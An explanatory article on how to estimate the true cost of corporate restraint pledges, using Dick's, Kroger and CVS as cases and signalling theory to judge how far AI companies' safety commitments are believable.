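# How to tell costly corporate restraint from cheap pledges, and what the tests say about AI companies

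## What it means for a pledge to cost something

Companies sometimes announce that they will stop selling a profitable product, or hold back from some activity, for the public good. Knowing what such a pledge costs the company helps people decide how far to believe the next one, but the cost is harder to work out than it looks. News reports usually give a year's sales of the abandoned product, but a company can give up a lot of sales and lose little profit, and sometimes it ends up making more money.

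Two American retailers made announcements of this kind in early 2018. Two weeks after a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida, Dick's Sporting Goods said it would stop selling assault-style rifles at its 35 Field & Stream stores. It also said it would not sell firearms to anyone under 21, high-capacity magazines, or bump stocks, which are attachments that make a semi-automatic weapon fire faster (full statement in Southern Maryland News Net, *Dick's Sporting Goods Will Stop Selling Assault-Style Rifles*, 2018). On 16 March the supermarket group Kroger announced that its Fred Meyer chain would leave the firearms and ammunition business. Kroger's *Firearm Sales Policy* (2018) put the revenue from that business at $7 million a year, about 0.006% of the group's sales.

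Kroger's promise was worded more strictly than Dick's. Fred Meyer was closing its whole gun department, while Dick's still sold shotguns and deer rifles to adults. Yet Dick's estimated that its new policy had cost about $150 million in sales, or 1.7% of annual revenue (BNN Bloomberg, 2019), a share nearly 300 times what Kroger gave up. Kroger was also leaving a shrinking business. It told CNN (2018) that demand for guns had softened for several years, that Fred Meyer's gun sales "continue to decline", and that the stores had already been moving away from gun departments to make better use of the space.

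An outsider would have found it hard to tell the two exits apart at the time, because several of the facts that make Kroger's look cheap held for Dick's too. On the day of the Dick's announcement, Wahba (2018), in *Dick's Bold Move on Assault Rifles Is Also Good Business*, called the business risk "relatively low". Only 35 stores still carried the rifles, hunting sales had been falling by double-digit percentages for several quarters, and the share price had risen 2%. The brokerage Wedbush Securities expected at most a small effect on sales and correctly saw fewer store visits as the main danger.

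### Pledge, restraint and counterfactual

A *pledge* is a company's public promise to do, or stop doing, something the law does not require of it. *Restraint* is actually giving up a sale, a product or an activity, whether or not the company pledged to do so first. Dick's took AR-15 rifles out of its main stores after the Sandy Hook school shooting of 2012, and its chief executive, Ed Stack, said in CBS News' *Corporations and guns* that the plan had been to "just take it off the shelf and not say anything". This was meant to be restraint without a pledge, but the news got out and a backlash followed. The company's 2018 promise about bump stocks was a pledge without restraint, because Dick's had never sold them.

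The *counterfactual* is what would have happened to the company without the pledge. Analysts have to estimate it, because nobody observes it. The encyclopedia article *Cost* defines the cost of an event as the most valuable opportunity forgone for it, but a company's accounts show only what happened with the pledge in place. Sales at Dick's stores open long enough to compare with the year before fell 3.1% in the fiscal year after the announcement, and Stack blamed much of the slump on guns, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Dick’s Sporting Goods CEO says overhauled gun policies cost the company* (2019). But *Dick’s CEO Says Its Assault Rifle Ban Will Weigh On Sales* (Wahba, 2018) reported that the company had just had a weak holiday quarter and gave a poor forecast for the year. Its executives also blamed heavy discounting in the trade and the decision by Under Armour, a major supplier,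 to sell through a rival chain. Some of the 3.1% would have been lost anyway. How much is a matter of judgement, which may partly explain why three different figures for the lost sales are in circulation: the company's $150 million, the quarter of a billion that Stack gave in interviews, and the roughly $300 million in *How Dick’s sporting goods is building a post-gun future* (Wahba, 2019).

*Gross cost* is the revenue or profit given up, before counting anything the company got in return. *Net cost* is expected profit without the pledge minus expected profit with it, all gains included. People often confuse the two, and they also confuse revenue with profit. In 2024 the National Center for Public Policy Research, a conservative group, cited a $250 million loss in shareholder value when it announced that it would criticise Dick's gun policies at the company's shareholder meeting. Casey pointed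 out in *Taking a Stand Against Gun Violence Pays Off for Dick’s Sporting Goods* that Stack had been talking about sales. At the 28.6% gross margin that Dick's reported for a later quarter, $250 million of lost sales is about $72 million of gross profit, or less if much of the loss was in guns, on which the chain's margins were unusually low.

### The net-cost identity

Net cost breaks down into six parts:

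Net cost = margin lost on the abandoned product
+ margin lost on accompanying sales
+ exit costs
− profit on substitutes
− regulation and liability avoided
− reputational gain

This breakdown is true by definition, so all the disagreement is about the numbers. Each line names one way profit with the pledge can differ from profit without it, and any effect not yet listed has to go under one of the six headings.

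The *margin lost* is the revenue from the product minus the costs the company avoids by dropping it. It can be much smaller than the revenue, as it was with guns at Dick's.

*Accompanying sales* are the other things the same customers would have bought. Losing these was probably the largest cost for Dick's. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that managers there knew hunters also came in for coats, boots and socks. Two weeks after the announcement, Stack told analysts that some people would stop shopping at Dick's "for anything", though he cautioned that it was too early to judge the effect.

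*Exit costs* are the one-off expenses of stopping. Dick's turned about $5 million worth of unsold rifles into scrap metal when it could have returned them to the manufacturers. Two years later it decided to remove the hunting department from 440 more stores, and Ryan, writing for a sporting-goods trade publication, reported a $13.1 million write-down of stock and a $35.7 million impairment charge on a trademark and store assets. An impairment charge lowers an asset's recorded value because the asset is expected to earn less in future, so an analyst who adds the charge to the lost future margin may count the same loss twice.

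*Profit on substitutes* is what the company earns by selling something else to the same customers or from the same shelves. In late 2018 Dick's replaced hunting goods with other merchandise in ten stores. Sales in those stores rose and their margins improved strongly, according to Dick's Sporting Goods' *DKS Q4 2018 Earnings Call*. But the company had picked stores where hunting was doing badly, so the result is weak evidence about the rest of the chain. A retailer can also replace a weak department without making a pledge, and any profit it would have earned that way anyway doesn't offset the pledge's cost. The same caution applies to a Harvard Business School case study, summarised in Axios' *What happened when Dick's Sporting Goods took a stand on guns* (2022), in which the chain made up its losses over time through apparel. The recovery in total sales doesn't show that the pledge was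 free, because the apparel might have sold just as well alongside the rifles.

*Regulation and liability avoided* covers the expense of complying with rules on the product and the lawsuits the product might have brought. When the discount chain Target stopped selling cigarettes in 1996, it denied that appeals from anti-smoking groups had played any part. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Target Stores to Stop Selling Cigarettes*, the company said the crackdown on sales to minors had raised its costs, in some cases by forcing it to install new display cases and keep the cigarettes under lock and key. Target saved that expense by quitting.

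*Reputational gain* is the extra profit from customers, employees, business partners or officials who think better of the company. It can be negative. Customers boycotted Dick's, for example, and more than 60 employees quit. An analyst can count a boycott as lost accompanying sales or as a negative reputational gain, but not both.

### A worked example

Suppose a firm drops a product with $100 million in yearly sales at a 20% margin, losing $20 million of profit a year. Half of the customers switch to another of the firm's products, where they spend $50 million at a 30% margin, which brings back $15 million. The firm also saves $3 million a year in compliance costs for the old product. For simplicity, the other three lines are zero.

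| Line of the identity | Working | $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Margin lost on the abandoned product | 20% of 100 | +20 |
| Profit on substitutes | 30% of 50 | −15 |
| Regulation avoided | compliance spending saved | −3 |
| Net cost | 20 − 15 − 3 | 2 |

The firm can truthfully announce that it has walked away from a $100 million business. Its profit falls by $2 million a year.

The result depends heavily on *s*, the share of customers who switch. The net cost in millions of dollars is 20 − 30*s* − 3, which reaches zero when *s* is about 57%. Above that share, the firm profits from its pledge. If only a quarter switch, the net cost is $9.5 million. Because the $2 million net cost is a small difference between larger numbers, modest errors can change it substantially. If the estimated switching share is off by five percentage points, the net cost could be as low as $0.5 million or as high as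 $3.5 million. Published estimates of net cost therefore deserve a wide margin of doubt, even when each input looks solid.

The lines set to zero can matter just as much. Suppose the customers who left had also been spending $20 million a year on the firm's other goods, at a 25% margin. Losing that profit would raise the net cost from $2 million to $7 million. The example also covers only one year. A full estimate would add up the net cost for each year the pledge lasts, give less weight to distant years, and allow for changes in the old product's sales over that time.

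### Expected cost and realised cost

*Expected cost* is the net cost a company could foresee on the day it decided, and *realised cost* is the net cost that actually resulted. The two can differ greatly. The definition of net cost includes the word "expected" because only expected cost bears on motive. A company cannot act on information that does not yet exist.

Suppose the invented firm's managers thought that only a tenth of the customers would switch. They expected a net cost of 20 − 3 − 3, or $14 million a year, and went ahead anyway. Then half of the customers switched, and the pledge cost $2 million a year. A critic who looked only at the later accounts would call the pledge cheap, although the managers had been ready to lose seven times as much. Now suppose instead that the managers expected 60% to switch, which would leave the firm $1 million a year better off, but only a tenth did.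 The accounts would show a cost of $14 million, and the company could cite it for years as proof of its principles, even though its managers had expected the pledge to make money.

The economist James Buchanan argued in *Cost and Choice* (1969) that the cost that influences a decision is the value the chooser puts on the rejected option at the moment of choosing. After that the rejected option is gone, and no later measurement can recover its value. Econlib's *Cost and the Agony of Choice* lists among his conclusions that only the decision-maker can measure cost. Taken strictly, that would rule out any measurement by outsiders. They can still try to estimate something narrower than Buchanan's cost, namely the profit that a well-informed person inside the company would have forecast with and without the pledge. Budgets, board papers, sales trends and remarks to investors from before the decision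 or just after it are all evidence about that forecast, and outsiders can argue over them.

Stack told CBS News that he had expected the under-21 rule and the other changes to cost a quarter of a billion dollars, and that the company lost about that much. The match is weak evidence of what he expected, because he gave both numbers in 2019, when he already knew the outcome, and neither agrees with the company's own estimate of $150 million. There is better evidence that the company expected some loss. Many people inside it had warned that the age limit would drive customers away, and Stack's memoir, though it also came out afterwards, describes days of internal argument over the financial risk. His remarks to analysts, two weeks after the announcement, came before the results were in. So the executives very probably did expect to lose sales, and on a scale that Kroger never faced. But Dick's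 has never disclosed what share of its sales came from guns, so an outsider cannot work out how much profit they expected to lose, or fill in even the first line of the identity.

Realised cost is still some evidence of sacrifice. If a company forecasts competently, what a policy actually cost roughly indicates what the company expected it to cost. And a company that keeps a policy after seeing its cost is in effect deciding again, with better information. After a bad year in 2018, Dick's took hunting goods out of 125 more stores, then announced the 440. Those later steps are weaker evidence of sacrifice than they seem, because by then the ten-store trial had suggested that the company would do better without the department in weak locations.

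Signalling theory, in economics, explains why an expensive act can convince people when words do not. It also uses the cost the company expected.

### The tests

No single method fills in all six lines, so people combine several partial tests to estimate what a pledge cost. Historians use company archives, economists use prices and sales data, and regulators use forecasts made before a rule takes effect. People judging AI companies usually have less evidence, because many of the relevant figures are private.

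- Counting forgone revenue and profit means multiplying the abandoned sales by their margin and adding the lost accompanying sales, which historians do from internal records and financial analysts from annual reports.
- An event study, a standard tool of financial economists, reads the value of the news from the movement of the company's share price around the announcement.
- Checking for earlier decline means asking whether the product was already fading, which historians judge from its past sales and economists by comparing the company with similar ones that made no pledge.
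- Checking for substitutes means asking whether the company had a replacement ready and what it would earn on it, a question that historians have put to the chemical maker DuPont over its withdrawal from CFCs, the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, and that regulators ask when they estimate what a ban would cost an industry.
- Counting what the pledge earned back means adding up the customers, contracts, recruits and lighter regulation that came with it, work that falls mostly to economists and business-school researchers.
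- Checking when the cost falls due means asking whether the promise binds now or only if some condition is met, and it matters most to people judging AI companies, many of whose safety commitments take effect only when a model reaches a stated level of capability.

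## Why cost can make a pledge believable

A company that cares nothing for the public good wants people's trust as much as one that cares a great deal does. Customers, officials and recruits need a way to tell them apart. Economists have worked out when a company's word is enough to do this and when it takes an expensive act.

### Cheap talk

*Cheap talk* is a statement that costs the speaker the same whether it is true or false. Even a $1 million advertisement in which a company promises to act responsibly is cheap talk, because the company pays the $1 million whether or not it means the promise.

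Cheap talk can still carry information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something that a receiver does not. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. When their interests differ, the sender reveals only a rough category, not the exact truth.

Suppose a product's danger can be anything from 0 to 10, with all values equally likely, and only the manufacturer knows the figure. A regulator wants the strictness of its rules to match the danger, while the manufacturer wants rules one point laxer. If the regulator believed the reports, a manufacturer whose product rated 6 would report 5. The regulator would expect this and add a point, the manufacturer would lower its figure further, and exact figures would soon be useless.

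The regulator can still believe a rougher report. The manufacturer says "high" if the danger is above 7 and "low" if it is below, and the regulator sets the strictness at the middle of the reported range, 8.5 or 3.5. If the danger is 6, the manufacturer wants rules of 5, which is closer to 3.5, so it truthfully says "low". If the danger is 8, it wants rules of 7, which is closer to 8.5, so it truthfully says "high". If the manufacturer wanted rules 2.5 or more points laxer than the danger level, the regulator could not believe even this rough report. Crawford and Sobel found more generally that talk is more informative when the two sides want more similar things.

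Pledges don't work well as cheap talk, because a company wants to be trusted whether or not it deserves to be. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides *Cheap Talk* (2024), no message can be informative when the sender wants the same response whatever the truth is. The only stable outcome is then a *babbling equilibrium*, which *Signaling Games* (2007) defines as one in which the sender's behaviour doesn't depend on what kind of sender it is, and the receiver's response doesn't depend on the message.

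Most theory covers either talk of this kind or information that a speaker can withhold but cannot falsify, according to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*. Many company statements fall between the two, since a false statement to investors can lead to a lawsuit, though a vague promise to be responsible rarely does.

### The separating condition

A *costly signal* is an act that an insincere company would find too expensive to copy. The idea comes from Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which uses education as its example. An employer cannot tell weak workers, worth 1 to the firm, from strong workers, worth 2. In the model, education doesn't make workers more productive, but *y* units of it cost a weak worker *y* and a strong worker only *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* units and 1 to everyone else.

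A worker who doesn't meet the requirement gets 1. A weak worker who meets it gets 2 − *y*\*, which is less than 1 when *y*\* is above 1. A strong worker who meets it gets 2 − *y*\*/2, which is more than 1 when *y*\* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly. Raising it from 1.1 to 1.9 doesn't sort them any better and only makes the strong workers spend more.

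The same reasoning applies to pledges. Suppose that being believed is worth 5 to a firm, perhaps through customers and recruits. Keeping a certain pledge costs a careful firm 2 and a careless firm 10. Suppose also, for now, that a firm that makes the pledge has to keep it. The careful firm gains 5 − 2 = 3 by pledging, while the careless firm would lose 10 − 5 = 5. Only the careful firm pledges, and outsiders are right to believe it. The *separating condition* is

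cost to the careful firm < value of being believed < cost to the careless firm.

| Cost to careful firm | Cost to careless firm | Who pledges | What outsiders learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | careful firm only | which firm is careful |
| 4 | 6 | careful firm only | which firm is careful |
| 2 | 2 | both | nothing |
| 8 | 20 | neither | nothing |

Outsiders learn from the difference in cost between the two kinds of firm, not from the size of the sacrifice alone. A careful firm that gives up 4 is no more believable than one that gives up 2 if a careless firm would refuse in both cases. Even a large difference is not enough if both costs are above 5 or both are below it, as in the last row.

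In the third row, both firms pledge, so outsiders no longer fully believe either of them and a pledge is worth less than 5. If half of all firms are careful, it might be worth 2.5. That is still more than the cost of 2, so both firms keep pledging as long as outsiders assume that any silent firm is careless. Spence found the same thing in the job market, where a qualification that everyone obtains can remain a requirement even though employers learn nothing from it. An industry in which every company has published a similar code of conduct may be in this position.

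The example also shows that a believable pledge can be profitable. The 5 counts as reputational gain in the net-cost identity, so the careful firm's net cost is 2 − 5, or −3. Showing that a company made money from its pledge therefore doesn't show that the pledge was insincere. A critic would have to show that a careless company could have made money from it too.

Sometimes the difference in cost is financial. A product warranty costs a maker of reliable goods little and a maker of shoddy goods a lot, and an outside inspection costs most to a firm with something to hide. But a company that gives up a line of sales usually loses the same profit a careless company would. The two differ only in how much their owners mind the harm the sales would cause.

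Suppose both firms would lose 8 in profit by pledging, and the careful firm's owners value preventing the harm at 6. The pledge has a net cost of 2 for them, but it costs the careless owners the full 8, which is more than the 5 they would gain from the reputation. Here the size of the sacrifice does matter, because it has to exceed what an indifferent company would pay for the reputation. If the lost profit were only 4, the careless firm would pledge too. An estimate of forgone profit is therefore hard to interpret without an estimate of what the pledge could earn back.

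### Four ways to pay

So far the example has assumed that firms keep their pledges. If breaking a pledge carried no penalty, the careless firm would pledge, collect the 5 and carry on as before. Political scientists have studied this problem closely because governments often have reasons to bluff about what they will do in a crisis. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for a leader to be believed. A leader can *sink costs* by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops, or *tie hands* by creating costs that the leader bears only after backing down, above all the anger of voters who heard the promise.

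Dick's Sporting Goods sank a cost when it scrapped its unsold rifles, because nothing it did later could recover the money. It also tied its hands, at least loosely, by announcing its policy in public. If the rifles had reappeared in its stores, reporters would have compared that with the announcement.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two types differ in when the sender bears the cost and whether that cost depends on the sender keeping its word. These two differences allow four combinations, so Quek added the two missing types.

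*Instalment costs* fall due in the future whatever the sender does. In Quek's example of a nuclear base in an allied country, building the base is a sunk cost and maintaining it is an instalment cost. A company takes on instalment costs if it signs a ten-year contract with outside safety inspectors and cannot cancel it. If it can cancel, outsiders have to guess whether it will go on paying, and the signal is weaker. A retailer that gives up yearly profit by not selling rifles also sends this weaker signal, because it can restock them.

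*Reducible costs* are costs the sender takes on at the outset and can recover, wholly or partly, by doing what it said. One of Quek's everyday examples is packing your bags before threatening to move out. A carmaker takes on a reducible cost if it promises to stop making petrol cars and immediately builds a battery factory, because most of the investment is wasted unless the company makes the switch.

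Most real acts combine several types. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that mobilising troops both costs money at once and improves the odds of winning, so it sinks costs and ties hands together. Bluffing is possible in his model, though not in the models that treated the two mechanisms separately. The separation in the two-firm example may therefore be less reliable for a real pledge that mixes mechanisms.

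Quek also tested whether people respond to these costs as the theory predicts. In December 2017 he had 1,707 American adults read a scenario in which one country threatens another with war over territory. Each participant read about one mechanism with a cost of 0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant "extremely costly", and rated from 0 to 6 how likely the country was to carry out its threat.

| Mechanism | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
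|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A low cost was no more convincing than no cost, except when the country could get its money back by following through. Quek suggests, following Fearon, that a half-hearted signal may reveal a lack of resolve. For the same reason, a company might gain nothing from a token sacrifice. People also believed costless threats more than the theory predicts. In the sunk-cost experiment, 54% of those who read about one found it credible.

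All four threats in the first column cost nothing, yet their ratings range from 3.11 to 4.45. That gap is wider than the 0.85 points that a high sunk cost added, so the wording of the stories probably mattered about as much as the costs. Because the countries were invented, the experiment could measure what participants believed but not whether they were right.

### Costly signals in AI

A 2023 brief, *Decoding Intentions*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), brought the four mechanisms into AI policy. It mainly advises policymakers on how governments and companies can show their intentions and read those of others. Its case studies cover military AI, governments' promotion of "democratic AI", and companies' release of large language models. The last of these includes Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude in 2022.

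The brief's examples of tying hands include public commitments to test AI models. Its examples of sunk costs include licensing rules and large investments in testing facilities. Its instalment costs include tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres, and continued verification of AI systems. Its reducible costs include investment in models whose workings people can interpret.

CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a price if it backs down. This definition fits tying hands well but leaves out sunk costs, which the sender bears either way. It also leaves out the comparison on which Spence's argument depends, with what the same act would cost an insincere sender. Some of the examples look weak by that comparison. A careless AI company would also test its models, if only to sell them, and research on interpretability can help it build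 better products. A company that obeys a licensing law shows little about its intentions, because the law leaves it no choice. Chip accounting looks stronger, because an open company would have to do some paperwork and give up some confidentiality, while a company that wanted to train a dangerous model in secret would have to give up the plan or risk discovery.

The brief warns that some signals are unintentional, that officials can misread signals, and that companies may think about the costs differently from governments.

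Patell and Guest (2026) raise a more basic doubt in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which is about military restraint by states. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They worry that an aggressive state gains more from being trusted than a peaceful one does, because trust gives it time to build an overwhelming advantage. It would therefore accept any sunk or instalment cost that a peaceful state would accept.

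The argument depends on the two-firm example's assumption that being believed is worth the same to both firms. Suppose instead that it is worth 5 to the careful firm and 20 to the careless one, which would use the trust to do things that regulators would otherwise stop. The careless firm then gains 10 after paying its cost of 10. Both firms pledge, even though keeping the pledge costs the careless firm five times as much as the careful one.

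Patell and Guest describe two further problems. The *power shift* problem is that a penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a state that powerful AI has made much richer and stronger. The *type shift* problem is that intentions change as new people take over or the same people gain more power, so even an honest signal can go out of date. They think reducible costs are among the more promising mechanisms, and discuss escrow, in which a third party holds assets that the sender forfeits if it breaks its word. If the assets come back on a fixed date, though, an aggressive state can wait until then. The United States could avoid this problem by keeping many of its AI chips in a foreign jurisdiction and using them remotely, so that the host could seize them at any time.

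They do not conclude that costly signals are useless. Reassurance is easier when rivals are unsure whether an overwhelming advantage is possible, or whether the United States would abuse it, because a small increase in confidence may then be enough. The argument is also weaker for companies. A company that breaks a pledge still has to deal with courts, customers and regulators, whereas a state with an overwhelming advantage might not have to answer to anyone. But companies can also differ in how much they gain from being trusted, especially when the reward is lighter regulation, and a company's intentions can change quickly under a new chief executive or owner.

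### Errors, empty promises and sincere firms

A company can make an expensive pledge by mistake. If a careless firm estimates the cost of a pledge at 4 when it is really 10, it will pledge, and outsiders won't be able to tell it from a careful firm. Suppose the two kinds of firm are equally common, every careful firm pledges, and one careless firm in ten pledges by mistake. About 91% of the firms that pledge are then careful. If careless firms are four times as common as careful ones and three in ten make the mistake, the share falls to 45%. In a business where forecasts are poor, an expensive pledge is therefore weaker evidence that a firm is careful.

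Vanity has a similar effect. A chief executive who enjoys applause may commit the shareholders to a cost of 10 for a reputation worth 5. But such an executive may well keep the pledge for as long as people are watching, so outsiders can sometimes predict the company's behaviour without knowing its motive. The company doesn't need to intend a signal, either. Spence notes that a student need not think of education as signalling, and Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, makes the same point about AI developers, whose visible actions can all inform observers, intentionally or not.

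Cheap pledges can also be useful without being evidence of sincerity. Rosenstock discusses the possibility that well-meaning AI companies cannot afford better practices on their own, and that signals of willingness to cooperate could help them adopt those practices together. Cheap talk can be enough if the rivals' interests are closely aligned. Suppose each of two companies earns 3 by racing whatever the other does, 6 if both hold back, and nothing if it holds back alone. The announcement "we will hold back if you do" is then believable, because a company that planned to race would gain nothing by lying. If racing against a rival that held back paid 8 instead of 3, both would make the announcement and then race. Whether cheap pledges can coordinate AI companies therefore depends on how much a company gains by racing while its rivals hold back, which outsiders can only estimate.

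Breaking a pledge can hurt a company even if making it required no sacrifice. Once a company has published a specific promise, journalists, employees and legislators can hold it to the wording. Fearon calls this tying hands, and it can constrain even a company that never meant the promise. It works only if someone is willing to punish a breach and the wording is precise enough for people to recognise one. A breach of a promise to "take safety seriously" would be hard to recognise.

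Finally, restraint may be cheap for a sincere company. The separating condition leads us to expect this, since restraint costs the careful firm less, so a low cost is not evidence of bad faith. Kroger's managers may have cared a great deal about gun violence when they closed Fred Meyer's gun departments. But an indifferent supermarket group would also have lost very little by leaving a shrinking business, so the closure gives outsiders almost no reason to change their opinion of Kroger.

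Some sincere companies have no good signal available. In Spence's example, workers can buy education only in blocks of 1 or 3 units. One unit is too little to deter weak workers, and three units cost strong workers more than the higher wage is worth. A sincere company has the same problem if it can choose only between making a statement any rival could copy and closing its main business.

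## Counting the revenue and profit given up

To judge whether an indifferent company would have made the same pledge, outsiders first need to know how much profit the company gave up. For each year they add up the profit lost on the abandoned product and on accompanying sales, and subtract whatever the company wins back by selling something else. Then they add the exit costs and extend the loss over as many years as it would have lasted:

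forgone profit = *E* + *L*₁/(1 + *r*) + *L*₂/(1 + *r*)² + …

*E* is the exit cost, *L*₁ and *L*₂ are the profits lost in the first and second years, and *r* is the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which people value later money less than money now. The sum covers the first four lines of the net-cost identity and leaves out regulation and reputation.

CVS's decision to stop selling tobacco is a good example because the company published more of the figures needed for this calculation than most companies do. On 5 February 2014 the company, then called CVS Caremark, announced that its more than 7,600 American drugstores would stop selling tobacco by 1 October. It also ran a large pharmacy benefit business, which manages drug coverage for employers and insurers. That September it removed the last cigarettes from its shelves and renamed itself CVS Health.

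### Sales and margin

On the day of the announcement, CVS told investors that it would lose about $2 billion of revenue a year "from the tobacco shopper" (CVS Caremark, *Form 8-K Project Better Health*, 2014). The figure, which newspapers repeated widely, was 1.6% of the $126.8 billion in sales that CVS Caremark (2014) reported for 2013. Only about $1.5 billion of the $2 billion was tobacco. Executives explained six days later that the other $0.5 billion was what smokers bought along with their cigarettes (CVS Caremark, *Q4 2013 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2014).

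A company knows its own sales, so outsiders have little reason to doubt a figure like this one, but they have more reason to watch which figure the company stresses. A company wants its sacrifice to look large to the public and small to shareholders. CVS addressed both groups in one short notice, which gave the lost sales and also told investors that the exit did not change its profit forecasts for 2014 or the next five years. Figures given to investors are usually safer to rely on, since executives can be sued over them.

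Margins are harder to find because companies rarely publish them for a single product, so an outsider might use an average across products. In the last quarter of 2013, CVS's stores had a gross margin of 30.7%, which subtracts only the cost of the goods, and an operating margin of 9.7%, which also subtracts the cost of running the stores. On $2 billion of sales, the lost profit would be $614 million a year using the gross margin and $194 million using the operating margin.

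Applying CVS's gross margin to its lost tobacco sales overstates the profit it gave up, because tobacco earned less than the other goods at the front of the store, as Larry Merlo, the chief executive, told analysts on CVS Health's third-quarter call (2014). Using the operating margin understates the lost profit, because a store that stops selling cigarettes still pays its rent and most of its wages.

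CVS forecast that it would lose about 17 cents of earnings per share in a full year, so outsiders don't have to estimate the loss. Earnings per share is profit after tax divided by the number of shares, so anyone can convert the forecast to dollars using the share count and tax rate in the company's accounts.

| Step | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco sales | CVS's figure | $1.5 billion |
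| Other goods in the same basket | CVS's figure | $0.5 billion |
| Revenue given up each year | 1.5 + 0.5 | $2.0 billion |
| Loss per share in a full year | CVS's forecast | 17 cents |
| Profit given up, after tax | $0.17 × 1.2 billion shares | about $200 million |
| Profit given up, before tax | 200 ÷ (1 − 0.39) | about $330 million |

The yearly loss to shareholders was therefore about a tenth of the headline figure and about 4% of CVS's profit. PBS, quoting Forbes, reported the 17 cents as 40% of annual earnings, which was ten times too high, since CVS expected to earn between $4.36 and $4.50 a share in 2014. For 2014, when the stores would still sell tobacco for much of the year, CVS forecast a loss of 6 to 9 cents a share, or roughly $70 million to $110 million after tax.

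The $330 million in lost profit implies a margin of about 17% on the $2 billion in lost revenue. If the other goods in the basket, which made up a quarter of that revenue, earned 30%, close to the stores' average, they would account for $150 million of the lost profit, or nearly half. That would leave $180 million for tobacco, a margin of 12%. CVS did not publish this split, but the example shows why an estimate that counts only the abandoned product can miss much of the cost.

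Dropping a low-margin product also raises a company's average margin, even as its profit falls. CVS reported better front-of-store margins in the autumn of 2014 and attributed a little under a third of the improvement to no longer selling tobacco. That part of the improvement could be mistaken for a financial gain from the pledge, but dropping tobacco reduced CVS's profit.

### The other things smokers bought

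CVS had good data for estimating accompanying sales, since customers used its loyalty card for about 85% of front-of-store purchases. But Merlo confirmed on the February call, in answer to Credit Suisse analyst Edward Kelly, that the $0.5 billion covered only goods that smokers bought in the same basket as tobacco. He also agreed with Kelly that CVS would have to watch what happened to smokers' other trips. If a smoker moved all of her shopping to the petrol station, CVS would lose more than it had forecast.

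Some of CVS's evidence pointed to a small spillover. About 97% of its tobacco transactions were for single packs rather than cartons, which suggests that people bought cigarettes there for convenience. A year later, on CVS Health's fourth-quarter call (2015), Merlo said that the lost tobacco sales had gone mostly to convenience stores and petrol stations, and that he could see no effect on prescriptions.

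CVS Health's own figures cannot establish how much its tobacco exit cost. Its annual results (2015) show that front-of-store sales at stores open long enough to compare were 7.2% lower in the last quarter of 2014 than a year earlier. CVS estimated that the exit had lowered the growth rate by about 8 percentage points, one point less than it had expected. But it calculated this by removing tobacco sales, and its estimate of what customers bought along with tobacco, from both years. If smokers had also stopped coming in for shampoo, CVS would have counted that loss as weak underlying sales, not as a cost of the exit.

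*What Happens When a Retailer Drops a Product Category?* (Goli and Chintagunta, 2021) gives an independent estimate. It studies an unnamed "national pharmacy chain", though CVS was the only one that had stopped selling tobacco. Using a difference-in-differences design, it compares the change in sales at rival pharmacies near the chain's stores with the change at rivals that were not near one. Each 1% gain in rivals' cigarette sales came with a 0.04% gain in their revenue from non-tobacco goods. Household purchase records showed that people made fewer of the trips to the chain on which they used to buy tobacco. Nonsmokers went more often, but their extra spending did not seem to make up for what smokers spent elsewhere. Town bans on pharmacy tobacco sales in Massachusetts produced similar losses, which suggests that customers were responding more to the lack of tobacco than to the company's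 motives.

INFORMS's *Banning Unhealthy Products in Plea for Public Health Has Financial Downfalls* (2021), a release from the journal's publisher, sums this up as a 4% fall in sales of other goods. It also gives 4% as the upper figure for the fall in "gross sales", a different quantity, so the number is best read as approximate. CVS's forecasts for 2015 imply that the front of the store brought in about 30% of its retail sales, or $20 billion a year, of which $18.5 billion was not tobacco. CVS's estimate of $0.5 billion in accompanying sales is 2.7% of that $18.5 billion. A 4% fall would be about $740 million and, at a 30% margin, would raise the yearly loss before tax from $330 million to about $400 million. CVS may have underestimated its loss, but not by enough to change the overall conclusion.

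### Sales won back, and the cost of stopping

A retailer that stops selling a product can use the shelf space for something else. Tobacco took up 8 to 12 feet of space in a CVS store, and Merlo said that the company was testing replacements but that they would not bring in $2 billion. Any profit from the replacements should be subtracted from the profit CVS gave up, since dropping tobacco is what freed the space.

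CVS also said it had found "incremental opportunities" to offset the loss, and such offsets give a company the most room to shrink the cost. David Denton, the finance chief, said they included measures on sales, margins and expenses, and that CVS was not relying on share buybacks, which would have raised earnings per share without raising profit. But most of the help came from a strong pharmacy business, especially in generic drugs, and CVS would have had that strength with or without cigarettes. In the same week it raised its first-quarter forecast by 7 cents a share. Denton said about half of this reflected better trading and the rest came from the timing of profits within the year. CVS left its full-year forecast unchanged because gains elsewhere had offset the lost tobacco profit. If it had kept selling tobacco, it could have raised that forecast too.

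Exit costs were small, as far as the accounts show. CVS's results for 2014 separate out two one-off items, a loss on repaying debt early and a legal settlement from the year before, neither related to tobacco. Cigarettes sell quickly, and seven months' notice gave the stores time to run down their stock. Whether to count other expenses as exit costs is a matter of judgement. CVS launched a national programme to help people stop smoking, according to Chain Store Age, and changed its name, but both also served as advertising.

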